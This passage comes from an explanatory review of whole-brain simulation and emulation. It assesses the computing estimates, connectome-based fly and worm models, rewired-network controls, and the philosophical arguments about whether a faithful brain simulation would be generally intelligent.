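CerebroSim's average of 1,160 synapses per neuron could result from very different distributions of synapses. If nearly all of them were in the cortex, its 16 billion neurons would have about 6,000 each, close to the real number. If they were spread evenly across the brain's neurons, each cortical neuron would have only a sixth of the real number, and each cerebellar granule cell would have hundreds too many. Feng and colleagues don't give separate figures for the cortex and cerebellum. Schons's estimate that the Fudan model has five to ten times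 too few synapses per neuron also makes most sense as a comparison with cortical cells. Judging whether a model has enough synapses requires the number per neuron in each region, and ideally for each cell type.

### What CerebroSim simulated

CerebroSim has more synapses than any other whole-brain simulation based on human scans, but its 100 trillion are still fewer than the neocortex alone is estimated to have. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into 19,968 voxels, small blocks of tissue from an MRI scan, and assigned neurons to each according to its volume of grey matter, the tissue that contains most of the cell bodies. The 18,432 cortical voxels contain about 16 billion neurons, or roughly 870,000 each, and the other 1,536 voxels contain about 70 billion in total.

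A diffusion scan supplied the long-range wiring. For each voxel, the team converted the strengths of its links to other voxels into probabilities. For example, if the scan gives links of strength 6, 3 and 1 to three other voxels, the chances of a connection going to each are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Chance then determines which neurons connect, so the scan sets only the pattern of links between voxels, each containing hundreds of thousands of cells or more.

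Each voxel contains a small circuit of LIF neurons, some excitatory and some inhibitory. The weights and delays come from bell-shaped distributions and stay fixed during the run. Random spikes stand in for background activity. Feng and colleagues left out plasticity because they think there isn't enough biological evidence to set its parameters across the whole brain. The model also has no neuromodulators, no body and no task.

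The published test of its activity is very limited. Feng and colleagues plotted the spikes of 5,638 neurons, about one in 15 million, from four voxels in the part of the cortex that processes touch. They described the firing as steadier in a "normal" version of the model and more irregular and clustered in an "epilepsy" version. They didn't compare either plot with spikes recorded from a person or an animal. Steady, unsynchronised firing is also weak evidence that the model is brain-like, because much simpler random networks produce it.

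Feng and colleagues report that the main calculation took just under 50 minutes, but they don't state how much biological time they simulated, so we can't work out the model's speed. It ran about 2,900 times slower than real time if the calculation covered one second of brain activity, but only about ten times slower if it covered five minutes, as the Fudan run did.

The measurements of computing performance are much stronger. When the team made both the network and the machine 128 times larger, the running time of the main simulation rose by only about 10 per cent. When they kept the whole-brain model the same size and used four times as many nodes, it ran nearly 3.8 times as fast. CerebroSim is therefore good evidence that supercomputers can handle spiking networks of this size, but it provides almost no evidence that this network behaves like a human brain.

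### Estimates of the computing power a brain needs

Published estimates of the computing power needed to match a human brain differ by a factor of up to a quadrillion, partly because researchers were answering different questions. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated what it would take to simulate a brain at each of their levels of detail. Joe Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, instead estimates how much computing a machine would need to perform the brain's tasks, even if it didn't work like a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues estimated the computing power needed to run fairly simple models of neurons and synapses.

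| Estimate | What the computer has to do | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | perform the brain's tasks, given the right software | 10¹⁵ probably enough; more than 10²¹ unlikely to be needed |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 3 | model the average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 4 | model individual spikes | 10¹⁸ |
| Zanichelli and colleagues | run simple neurons and synapses | about 10¹⁹ |
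| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 5 | model ion channels and voltages within cells | 10²² |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, level 9 | track the positions of protein complexes | 10³⁰ |

Estimates at the same level of detail can still differ greatly depending on how often the computer updates each synapse. If a model has 100 trillion synapses that each need ten operations per update, updating all of them every 0.1 milliseconds takes 10¹⁹ operations per simulated second. Updating a synapse only when a spike arrives takes 10¹⁵, if spikes arrive once a second on average. One of Carlsmith's methods also counts operations per spike. He multiplies 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses by 0.1 to 1 spikes a second and 1 to 100 operations per spike to get 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second.

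In the full text of their survey, Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that simulating a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs. They consider two cases, one with LIF neurons and simple synapses, and the other with five-compartment Hodgkin-Huxley neurons and synapses with short-term plasticity. The survey's website lists 1 to 2 terabytes of memory and 5 to 10 quadrillion operations a second, without specifying the neuron model. Schons uses the same numbers in his essay, where he describes each neuron as "the simplest possible entity" and puts the requirement at about 20 GPUs.

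A rough calculation supports his reading. A model of a mouse brain with about 220 billion synapses would have 5 to 9 bytes of memory per synapse, enough for only one or two numbers. The computing budget would allow two to five operations per synapse every 0.1 milliseconds. This is what one would expect for very simple synapses. The University of Sussex says that a mouse-sized model would need several terabytes, but its figure is for a trillion synapses, nearly five times as many.

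Neurons account for a small share of the computation unless they are modelled in great detail. At 1,000 operations per compartment per millisecond, 70 million five-compartment neurons would need 0.35 quadrillion operations a second, less than a tenth of the total. With 500 compartments per neuron, they would need 35 quadrillion, more than the synapses. Wang and Aimone expect that neurons may eventually require most of the computation as modellers add dendrites and learning.

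They also suggest that today's largest computers are roughly powerful enough to model every synapse in a human brain. They reason that the Fudan run included about a tenth of the brain's synapses and used about a tenth of the power of an exascale computer, which can do 10¹⁸ operations a second. But they put the brain's total at a quadrillion synapses, and the Fudan run's 47.8 trillion is closer to a twentieth of that. The share would be larger with lower estimates of the total. CerebroSim has since simulated twice as many synapses, which supports their conclusion for simple, fixed synapses. Neither run shows that current machines could handle realistic dendrites and learning at the same scale.

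All these estimates are for running a finished model. Fitting the model to data could take much more computation, because the modeller may have to run it many times with different parameters. Zanichelli and colleagues give no general figure for fitting because the amount of computation depends heavily on the model and the data.

### Neuromorphic machines and the need for speed

Speed matters most for models that learn. A simulation running 120 times slower than real time takes ten years to simulate a month of brain activity. If a generic human-like brain needed 20 years of experience to reach adult abilities, simulating that development would take 2,400 years. Wang and Aimone want simulations to run much faster than real time, since many brain disorders develop over weeks or months.

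Neuromorphic computers are one possible way to run a brain-sized model. They place memory close to the circuits that use it, and many of them compute at a synapse only when a spike arrives. IBM's TrueNorth is an early example. SpiNNaker, at the University of Manchester, connects a million small processors through a network designed for very short messages, and its designers aimed to simulate up to a billion simple neurons in real time. Intel's Hala Point, installed at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, supports 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses.

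Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that updating synapses only when spikes arrive could reduce the computing needed to simulate a whole brain by a few orders of magnitude. The reduction is smaller if the network is dense and active, because the computer then has to manage a huge number of events at once. The approach also suits Hodgkin-Huxley neurons poorly, because their voltages and ion channels change continuously even when no spikes arrive.

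Current neuromorphic machines also have too few synapses. Hala Point has room for only about 110 per neuron when all its neurons are in use. Holding the 164 trillion synapses of a human neocortex would take nearly 1,300 such machines, and spikes travelling between machines would again have to cross slower links.

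## Testing a simulation against a living animal

A simulation can resemble a living brain in several ways, some much easier to achieve than others. Feng and colleagues showed only that a few thousand of CerebroSim's 86 billion neurons fired plausibly. Researchers who model worms, flies, fish and mice can test far more because they can record from known cells, switch those cells on or off, and watch what the animal does.

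### Five kinds of test

| Test | What the model has to do | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible activity | fire at realistic rates and with realistic irregularity | whether the right cells fire at the right times |
| Unseen recordings | predict activity that the modellers didn't use to build or tune it | whether the model has the right causes |
| Interventions | predict what happens when experimenters silence or stimulate chosen cells | whether it is right about other cells and other states of the animal |
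| Behaviour in a body | move a simulated body as the animal moves, with feedback from the senses | whether the brain model or the parts attached to it produce the movement |
| Learning | change its behaviour after an experience as the animal does | whether it could learn other things in the same way |

Each test is generally harder to pass than the one above it, but a harder test doesn't always give stronger evidence. Making a simulated fly walk takes a lot of engineering, yet the walking may depend very little on the brain model. Interventions are especially useful for judging an emulation because an emulation has to reproduce causes.

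Suppose a light drives two unconnected neurons, A and B, and B always fires twice as fast as A. A model in which A drives B, with B = 2A, fits every recording perfectly. The model predicts that silencing A will stop B, but the real B keeps firing. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard criteria for evaluating emulations, and want tests that include controlled interventions and behaviour in a body.

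In all five tests, a match is much weaker evidence if the modellers tuned the simulation to the same data. For example, if they adjusted the synaptic strengths until the firing rates agreed with a recording, that agreement doesn't test the simulation.

### Predicting recordings

Zebrafish larvae are transparent, so researchers can record calcium signals from most of the brain at once. ZAPBench, a benchmark that researchers at Google, Harvard and Janelia released in 2025, uses two hours of recordings from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish. A program receives past activity and has to forecast the next half minute. Zanichelli and colleagues welcome benchmarks of this kind, which are designed to let programs use a connectome as well as past activity. But a program can make good forecasts without modeling the wiring. Calcium signals are also much slower than spikes, so a good score doesn't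 show that a model gets spike timing right.

The best-known models trained on recordings are the mouse "digital twins", each an artificial neural network that predicts how particular neurons in one animal's visual cortex will respond to a video. In 2025 Eric Wang, Andreas Tolias and colleagues published a twin trained on the responses of mice watching natural videos. It also predicted responses to kinds of stimulus that weren't in its training data, such as moving dots. Researchers had already used similar networks to design images that should strongly excite chosen neurons, then confirmed the predictions in living mice. Stanford's Digital Brain Project also trains its models on recordings.

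These twins can be excellent predictors, and they let researchers try thousands of images before choosing a few for an experiment. But their internal units and connections don't correspond to the mouse's neurons and synapses. In Sandberg and Bostrom's terms, a twin is a simulation rather than an emulation. Removing one of its units is not equivalent to silencing a cell, so a researcher has no obvious way to use a twin to predict what a lesion or a drug would do. A modeller can silence individual neurons in the Fugaku mouse cortex, but its predictions of what any particular cell does are much less proven.

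Lappalainen and colleagues trained their fly vision model without neural recordings, so its agreement with 26 earlier studies can't be a result of fitting to such recordings. The comparison focused on the ten of their 50 models that detected motion best. Researchers already knew whether 32 of the cell types respond more to light or to dark. The median prediction of the ten models was right for all 32, and the best model was right for 30.

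The full set of 50 models shows that the task alone does little to determine how the simulated cells respond. A real fly's T4c cells respond to upward motion. The simulated T4c cells did too in some models, but in others they preferred downward motion or had no preference.

| Preference of the model's T4c cells | Average error on the motion task |
|---|---|
| Upward (correct) | 5.297 |
| Downward | 5.316 |
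| None | 5.357 |

The correct group of models did best, but its error was only 0.4 per cent lower than that of the group with the direction reversed, so task scores alone give little reason to trust one mechanism over the other. Recording from T4c in a fly is much more decisive because it rules out the models with the reversed direction. It also corrects the predictions for two of the cell types that feed into T4c, whose preferences for light and dark were reversed in those models too.

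These results depended on training as well as on the wiring. A separate trained network, the decoder, converted the activity of the model's neurons into an estimate of motion. But the decoder received activity from only one instant at a time, so it could not detect motion by itself.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested when this approach should work. They built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, recorded which neurons were connected but not how strongly, and trained new networks with the same connections. When the original had 10 per cent of all possible connections, the typical correlation between the responses of matching neurons was 0.85. With 80 per cent, it fell to 0.38, because a denser network has more ways to do the same task. Adding even noisy measurements of connection strength raised the correlation above 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected,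 which is encouraging, but these were small networks with a single known task.

### Predicting what happens when cells are switched on or off

The most thorough intervention tests of a whole-brain model are in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024). The paper models the fly brain with identical leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons. The connectome supplies the number of synapses, and software predictions of each neuron's transmitter determine whether it excites or inhibits. Shiu and colleagues didn't train the model. They took most of the neuron parameters from earlier work and left only one free, the strength per synapse.

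In one set of experiments, researchers looked for neurons that make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds with. They stimulated 106 cell types in the model at 50 spikes a second and checked whether MN9, a motor neuron that lifts part of the proboscis, fired. They then used light to activate the same cell types in living flies.

| | Flies extended the proboscis | Flies didn't |
|---|---|---|
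| Model predicted extension | 10 cell types | 1 |
| Model predicted no extension | 4 | 91 |

The model was right about 101 of the 106 cell types, or 95 per cent. That is less impressive than it sounds, because most cell types had no effect, and always guessing "no" would have been right for 92 of them, or 87 per cent. A more informative result is that the model found 10 of the 14 cell types that did have an effect, with only one false alarm. The result also depends on how strongly the modellers stimulate the neurons. At 200 spikes a second, the model produced five more false alarms.

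Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could test, 91 per cent agreed with experiments. Without the 106 cell types in the table, the figure is 84 per cent. That is still impressive for a model with one free parameter, especially as some of the predictions were unexpected. A group of taste neurons called Ir94e had seemed to attract flies to low levels of salt. The model predicted that activating them would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar, and living flies behaved that way. In the circuit for cleaning the antennae, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons connect to the same target cell, with 103 and 78 synapses. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate the target, and recordings confirmed it. Counting synapses between pairs of cells would have missed this difference, which arises in the model because the second group also excites inhibitory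 neurons that suppress the target.

The model's errors are also useful. Activating a cell type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but the model predicted no effect. Phantom is probably inhibitory and may work by silencing another inhibitory cell. Neurons in the model fire only when excited, so inhibiting one that isn't already firing changes nothing. The model also failed to predict the importance of a cell type called Usnea. Disrupting a gene needed to make neuropeptides in Usnea impaired feeding in the same way as silencing the cell, which suggests that Usnea signals with neuropeptides, which the model leaves out.

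To test whether the wiring mattered, Shiu and colleagues randomly reassigned the connection strengths. Stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons activated MN9 in every run with the real strengths but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled ones. This rules out that almost any network would give the same result. But the shuffle also changes the total input each neuron receives, so it doesn't show how much the result depends on the exact pattern of connections.

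The connectome predicted responses poorly in Randi and colleagues' tests in the worm, but this need not contradict the fly results, because the two tests measured different things. Most of the fly predictions were yes-or-no answers about feeding and grooming, which run through fairly direct pathways. The worm test required predicting the size of the response in thousands of pairs of neurons. Shiu and colleagues consider their fly model's absolute firing rates unlikely to be accurate. The fly results are good evidence that the model captures the main routes through two circuits of the fly brain, but not that it captures the brain's activity in general.

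Models trained on data can also learn from interventions. Benjamin Cowley of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory described one way to do this, called "knockout training", to The Transmitter. His team disabled groups of visual neurons in male flies, recorded how the males' courtship changed, and trained an artificial network to reproduce those changes when the matching units were disabled. The fly connectome, published later, confirmed some of the model's predictions. Knockout training gives a predictive model some causal information that an ordinary digital twin lacks.

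### Putting a brain model in a body

In a simulation with a body, movement changes what the animal senses, which changes what it does next. The body also adds unknowns, because the modeller has to decide how each sense activates neurons and how neurons move muscles. Any of these links can generate behaviour that should come from the simulated brain.

OpenWorm, a volunteer project to simulate *C. elegans*, has built a detailed model of the worm's body and muscles and tools for modelling its neurons. In its early demonstrations of crawling and swimming, the programmers supplied the wave of muscle contractions, so these demonstrations tested the body's physics rather than the nervous system.

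BAAIWorm, which Mengdi Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, connects a simulated worm brain to a simulated body. The brain has 136 multi-compartment neurons linked according to the connectome, and the body zigzags towards food much as a real worm does. But the modellers fitted the neurons to electrical recordings from a few cells, and adjusted the connection strengths until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings, so the model did not predict those correlations. They also trained the links from the motor neurons to the muscles to produce crawling, so the crawling depends on this training as well as on the wiring.

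A simulated animal can move realistically without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes a simulated fly that walks, flies and uses its eyes to steer. Its controller is an ordinary artificial neural network trained to copy the movements of real flies. Any claim that a connectome's wiring makes a virtual fly walk has to be judged against this example.

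In March 2026 the company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to clean its antennae, and ate. The company's founders and supporters called it an uploaded fly. An announcement reposted by Human Progress described behaviours "driven by the emulated brain's own circuit dynamics" and said that the underlying brain model, by Shiu and colleagues, had predicted motor behaviour with 95 per cent accuracy. That figure matches the result of the proboscis test, which did not measure walking.

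The company's own technical account is much more modest. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the team combined Shiu and colleagues' brain model, Lappalainen and colleagues' vision model and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. Every 15 milliseconds, the brain and body exchange information in four steps:

1. Events in the virtual world activate matching sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae.
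2. The activity spreads through the brain model.
3. The program reads a few descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the body, and turns their activity into simple instructions such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate controllers move the joints, and the movement changes what the fly senses.

The walking controllers had learned their movements by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each descending neuron would affect the body. A fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, but the program used only a handful. The visual input had little effect on what the simulated fly did. The model had no learning and hardly any internal states such as hunger. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's motion from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine.

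In Eon Systems' demonstration, the connectome helped determine when the simulated fly groomed or fed by carrying signals from sensory neurons to command neurons, while trained controllers determined how it walked. Shiu and colleagues' model could already carry signals along these feeding and grooming pathways without a body, so the demonstration added little evidence about the brain. Eon Systems agrees that the result doesn't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's whole range of behaviour.

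Critics of Eon Systems objected mainly to the word "uploaded". *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* reports that some neuroscientists accused the company of misleading conduct, and that the technical account strengthened their objections. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to Eon and president of the Brain Preservation Foundation, told the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. The brain-emulation group Carboncopies called for careful definitions and agreed criteria for success in *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*. Eon later described the system's parts openly, but the critics are right about the word, because the system fell well short of an emulation of a fly.

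A rival demonstration appeared about two weeks after the announcement, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) put a worm's nervous system in a fly's body. They sent signals from 148 sensors on the body to the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, and left the worm's 302 neurons and their synapses untrained. They then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs.

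The model walked realistically, with natural joint movements and well-coordinated legs. A worm has no legs, and a fly has more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons in total, so the worm's wiring can't contain instructions for walking like a fly. Brunton and colleagues conclude that a model can reproduce behaviour accurately without any biological accuracy. They think a random network would have worked just as well as the worm's.

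They didn't test this, however. In the reviews that the journal eLife published with the paper in August 2026, one reviewer asked them to replace the worm's connectome with a shuffled or random one. Another suggested that the worm's circuits might have supplied a useful rhythm, since worms also move by repeating a cycle. These are reasonable objections to the claim that the connectome contributed nothing in particular, but they don't weaken the main lesson, that realistic walking doesn't prove the simulated brain works like a real one.

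### Using rewired networks as controls

Modellers can test what the wiring contributes by changing it and leaving everything else the same. The simplest control is a random network with the same number of neurons and connections. But this also removes the highly connected neurons found in a real brain, and their absence alone could explain a poor result.

A degree-preserving rewiring is a stricter control. If neuron A connects to B and C connects to D, the program swaps the targets so that A connects to D and C connects to B. After millions of swaps, each neuron still has as many inputs and outputs as before, but it connects to different cells. If the rewired network does as well as the original, the behaviour doesn't depend on which neurons connect to which.

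Jin, Zhu and colleagues used both controls in *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026). Their model, FlyGM, passes signals through the fly brain's connectome to control a simulated body. The connection strengths stay fixed, but training sets how sensory signals enter the network, how neurons respond, and how the output neurons' activity becomes movement. Training also adjusts a separate set of values for each neuron. FlyGM first learned to imitate an ordinary artificial network that could already make the body walk, then improved by trial and error. Jin and colleagues trained the control networks the same way and measured how many degrees each simulated fly's body strayed from the intended orientation.

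| Network | Straight, 2 cm/s | Straight, 3 cm/s | Moderate turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connectome with signed synapse counts | 5.0 | 5.6 | 6.4 | 8.3 |
| Connectome with equal connections | 4.9 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 11.0 |
| Degree-preserving rewiring, equal connections | 7.8 | 7.8 | 9.7 | 13.6 |
| Random network, equal connections | 12.1 | 11.3 | 17.5 | 125.4 |
| Ordinary layered network | 6.8 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 13.9 |

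Jin and colleagues' main comparison sets the first row against the last three. On the sharp turn, the connectome outperforms its rewired version by about 5.3 degrees. But the rewired network's connections all had equal strength, while the connectome included synapse counts and inhibitory connections. The fair comparison uses the second row, where the gap is only about 2.6 degrees. So roughly half of the wiring's apparent advantage on the sharp turn came from the connection strengths and signs.

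The remaining gap appears in all four conditions, so the fly's wiring seems to help. But much of the performance came from training. The rewired network could also walk, and it turned about as well as the ordinary layered network. When Jin and colleagues removed each neuron's adjustable values from the equal-connection connectome, its error on the sharp turn rose to 13.2 degrees, about the same as the rewired network's. The comparison is uneven because the rewired network kept its own adjustable values, but it shows how much these values can contribute.

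FlyGM also treats glutamate as excitatory, whereas Shiu and colleagues' model and several others treat it as inhibitory in the fly. If the other models are right, many of FlyGM's connections have the wrong sign. It still walks well, most likely because training compensates for these errors. Jin and colleagues also tried an ordinary layered network of LIF neurons, which never learned to walk steadily. They take this as evidence that realistic neurons can't replace realistic wiring, but spiking networks are harder to train, which could explain the failure.

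Other studies have found smaller benefits from real wiring, or none. In *Topological Sensitivity in Connectome-Constrained Neural Networks*, Dhiman (2026) tested a model based on Lappalainen and colleagues' software. The connectome network seemed to have much lower errors early in training than a random network, but both had started with values from a model already trained on the connectome, which gave the connectome network a head start. When both started from the same random values, the advantage disappeared. An apparent difference in their average activity also disappeared when Dhiman used a degree-preserving rewiring. These results don't undermine Lappalainen and colleagues' predictions about individual cells, because although a rewired network may be just as easy to train, there is no reason to expect its cells to respond like the fly's.

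The fly's internal compass, a small circuit that tracks which way the fly is facing, gave a similarly uncertain result. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome and break trained circuit models* (2026) reports a test in which a trained network had to remember a direction. The network with the real wiring was off by 1.7 degrees and did better than 24 of 30 rewired networks in which each neuron kept the same number of connections. If the real wiring were no different from the others, it would still rank at least that high 23 per cent of the time ((6 + 1)/(30 + 1)), so its advantage could easily be luck. A comparison with only one or two rewired networks could have made the real wiring look either better or worse. In another test, where the network had to keep track of turns, all 30 rewired networks did better than the real circuit.

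The clearest evidence that wiring matters comes from models with no trained parts. In *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) modelled the circuits that control a fly's legs, using two separately mapped nerve cords. Each model had about 10,000 neurons and used synapse counts as fixed connection strengths. They stimulated two neurons known to start walking and recorded the motor neurons. They adjusted only three network-wide settings (the strengths of the connections, inhibition and stimulation) and repeated the same search for every rewired version of the network.

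Walking requires both a rhythm and opposing muscles that take turns contracting. Guan and colleagues measured this alternation by calculating the correlation ρ between the activity of the neurons that extend a joint and those that bend it. They averaged −ρ over 20 pairs of opposing muscle groups, counting a pair as zero if either side was barely active. A score of 1 would mean perfect alternation, and a negative score would mean that opposing muscles tended to contract together.

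| | First nerve cord | Second nerve cord |
|---|---|---|
| Rewired networks at least as rhythmic as the real one | 9 of 30 | 14 of 30 |
| Alternation score of the real network | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| Best score of any rewired network | 0.14 | 0.08 |

Rhythm was a poor test of the wiring because many rewired networks also had it. None of those networks had alternation, which made it a good test. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group through other cells, an arrangement the physiologist Charles Sherrington proposed more than a century ago. When Guan and colleagues exchanged inputs between opposing muscle groups, the alternation score fell below zero. Exchanging inputs within the same group preserved 81 to 96 per cent of the score.

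These results also bear on the digital sphinx, because if networks with scrambled wiring oscillate so readily, a rhythm from the worm's neurons would be unremarkable. Guan and colleagues' experiment is strong evidence about what the wiring does in the model, but weaker evidence about how a living fly walks. The model had no body or feedback from the legs, and they haven't yet compared its predicted timing with recordings from walking flies. The model's advantage over some of the rewired networks also disappeared in earlier tests that treated glutamate as excitatory.

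### Testing whether a model can learn

A connectome can also be the starting point for a network that learns tasks no fly performs. Hobbyists have made the male fly's connectome play the video game *Doom*. A fly has no neurons for pressing keys, so someone has to choose, or train a program to choose, which neurons receive the picture and which ones move the player and fire the gun. The score is very weak evidence about the fly's wiring unless it is compared with the score of a rewired network connected to the game in the same way.

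*A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) used a more careful design. It trained a network with the wiring of the male fly's nervous system, about 166,700 neurons and 25.6 million connections, on addition and language. It compared this network with rewired versions that had the same inputs, outputs, number of adjustable values and amount of training. This is a sound way to find out whether a fly's wiring is a good starting point for machine learning. It doesn't test whether the model learns like a fly, because the network is adjusted by an optimisation program rather than by the fly's own forms of plasticity.

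A simulation could be tested on something that living flies learn, such as avoiding a smell they have experienced together with an electric shock. A modeller could choose a plasticity rule in advance, give the model the same smell and a signal standing for the shock, and predict which smells flies will avoid afterwards and which cells must be silenced to prevent the learning. Both predictions could then be checked in living flies. Neither Shiu and colleagues' model nor Eon Systems' fly could be tested this way in its current form, because their synapses don't change with experience.

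## Whether a faithful brain simulation would be generally intelligent

No existing simulation learns as even a fly does, so nobody can yet test whether a faithful simulation of a human brain would be generally intelligent. The case that it would be has four premises:

1. Physical processes in the brain and body produce human intelligence.
2. A computer can calculate those processes closely enough.
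3. Some level of detail above individual molecules captures everything that matters for behaviour.
4. A model at that level, with suitable inputs, would behave as a brain does.

If all four are true, the model could learn and do what people can, so it would be generally intelligent.

Chalmers (2010) argues in *The Singularity* that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be an artificial intelligence of at least human level. By "machine" he means a complex system whose parts interact according to laws, and every other organ seems to be one. Sandberg and Bostrom list similar assumptions. They think no strong assumption about the metaphysics of minds is needed to conclude that an emulation could do everything a normal human job requires.

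All four premises are largely empirical. For example, whether a computer can calculate the brain's processes depends on what those processes are, and whether a model can ignore single molecules depends on how brains are organised. Only the step from behaving intelligently to being intelligent is a matter of definition.

The premise about the level of detail matters most in practice. Chalmers argues that a computer could simulate microscopic physics as closely as needed, which would make an emulation possible in principle even if every molecule mattered. But Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that tracking individual molecules would take 10⁴³ operations a second, nearly six trillion trillion times what the supercomputer El Capitan can perform.

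### Whether a computer can calculate what a brain does

Someone could reject the argument by holding that a nonphysical mind acts on the brain. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence that it affects behaviour in ways that can't be emulated. He doesn't consider the question entirely settled.

The physicist Roger Penrose accepts that the brain is a physical system but argues that thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that engineers could then build a machine that uses the same processes. Artificial intelligence would still be possible, but not by simulating a brain on an ordinary computer. Sandberg and Bostrom instead doubt that intelligence depends on quantum processes. They cite estimates that quantum states in neurons would break down within 10⁻¹³ seconds, about ten billion times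 faster than neurons normally signal. Supporters of quantum theories of mind suggest that something might protect these states, but Sandberg and Bostrom found no evidence that the states play an important role in intelligence. If the states did play such a role, an emulation might need 100 billion linked quantum computers, one for each neuron.

Brains also work with continuous quantities such as voltage, while digital computers store numbers in steps. This is a problem only if the steps are large enough to affect behaviour. A 16-bit number divides a range of 100 millivolts into 65,536 steps of about 1.5 microvolts each. Sandberg and Bostrom put the background noise in electrical recordings at tens of microvolts, so the noise would hide the steps.

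Shores (2011) objects in *Misbehaving Machines* that analogue processing and neural noise may matter. Noise certainly affects neurons, because some processes inside a synapse involve so few molecules that a single chance event can change the outcome. But a simulation can imitate this noise by adding random numbers with the same statistics. That would fail only if the brain's apparent noise contained a hidden pattern that behaviour depended on, and nobody has found such a pattern.

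### Whether a model can leave out the small details

Computers have scale separation because people designed them that way. An essay in The New Atlantis about IBM's "cat" simulation gives the example of a machine that stores symbols as magnetised spots on a tape. The tape's colour doesn't matter, because the machine's designers chose magnetism to represent the symbols. Nobody designed the brain, so researchers have to discover which of its properties matter. The essay criticises IBM's model for treating everything below the level of the neuron as irrelevant without justification.

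But scale separation can also arise in natural systems, without a designer. Sandberg and Bostrom give the example of a laser. Physicists can predict how its light grows and fades from a few large-scale quantities, without following each atom. For the brain, they consider a cut-off at the synapse and another at which a simulation could track a chemical's concentration instead of the positions of its molecules. A cut-off above the level of single neurons seems less likely to them. Only experiments can show whether brains have scale separation.

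In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that a brain emulation must capture more detail than the wiring diagram. Drugs can make a person sleepy, calm or excited within minutes, probably without changing any connections, and hormones such as testosterone also affect behaviour. If the relevant properties lie far below the level of the neuron, he argues, researchers would need to scan so much detail that emulation would lose its main attraction. If emulation required a molecule-for-molecule copy, it would be unfeasible for a very long time.

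This is a strong argument against assuming that a connectome is enough to reproduce a mind. But a simulation can include more than a wiring diagram without copying every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom consider a model that divides the brain into 10¹⁶ compartments and tracks the concentrations of 100 chemicals in each. It would need 10¹⁸ numbers, ten million times fewer than the roughly 10²⁵ molecules in a full molecular simulation. Such a model could represent the effect of a drug or a hormone.

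They also made informal estimates of which complications an emulation would have to include:

| Feature of the brain | Needed for an emulation? | Difficulty of including it |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term changes in synapses | very likely | minor |
| Neuromodulators and ion channels not yet discovered | very likely | minor |
| Chemicals that spread through the fluid between cells | somewhat likely | medium |
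| New neurons and changing branches | somewhat likely | medium |
| Glia | possible | minor |
| Electric fields that affect neighbouring neurons | possible | medium |
| Quantum computation | very unlikely | profound |
| Analogue computation | very unlikely | profound |

A computer could include the features they thought an emulation would probably need, and they considered the most troublesome features very unlikely to matter. They made these judgements in 2008, however, and later experiments on astrocytes have strengthened the case for including glia. "Minor" also refers to the difficulty of adding a feature to the program, and measuring what that feature does throughout a human brain could be much harder.

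An emulation probably doesn't need to capture the brain's activity at the moment of scanning. Some people have recovered after nearly drowning in cold water, even though their brain activity had stopped. Their memories and skills must have survived in the brain's structure and chemistry. An emulation that started without the original brain's activity might therefore lose only the most recent memories.

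### Small errors and different histories

Even a model with the right level of detail would contain errors. According to an essay in The New Atlantis, these might cancel out like noise, or build up into wild differences in behaviour, as they can when a computer processor malfunctions at a low but regular rate. Many defenders of emulation reply that brains are so redundant that they create order from disorder, but the essay argues that nobody knows how this happens or which details belong to the disorder.

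Greater precision does little to extend how long a model can match a chaotic system. Suppose any difference between a brain and its model doubles every 10 milliseconds. An initial error of one part in a billion then becomes as large as the signal after 30 doublings, or 0.3 seconds. Making the model a thousand times more precise would delay this by only another 0.1 seconds. No practical improvement would let the model follow the brain's exact activity for a whole day.

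A brain simulation doesn't have to do exactly what the original brain would have done to be generally intelligent. A living brain is noisy, and a few chance events could have sent the same person's thoughts in another direction. Sandberg and Bostrom's looser test therefore requires only behaviour that the original could have shown. Weather models meet a similar standard. They can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day next year, but they can produce realistic weather for that time of year.

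This reply works for errors that send the model along a different but typical path, but not for errors that all push in the same direction. If every inhibitory synapse in the model were 10 per cent too weak, for example, the whole network might become overexcited and have seizures. The brain's tolerance of random noise doesn't show that it would tolerate consistent errors, and simplified models tend to make consistent errors because they apply the same simplification to every cell.

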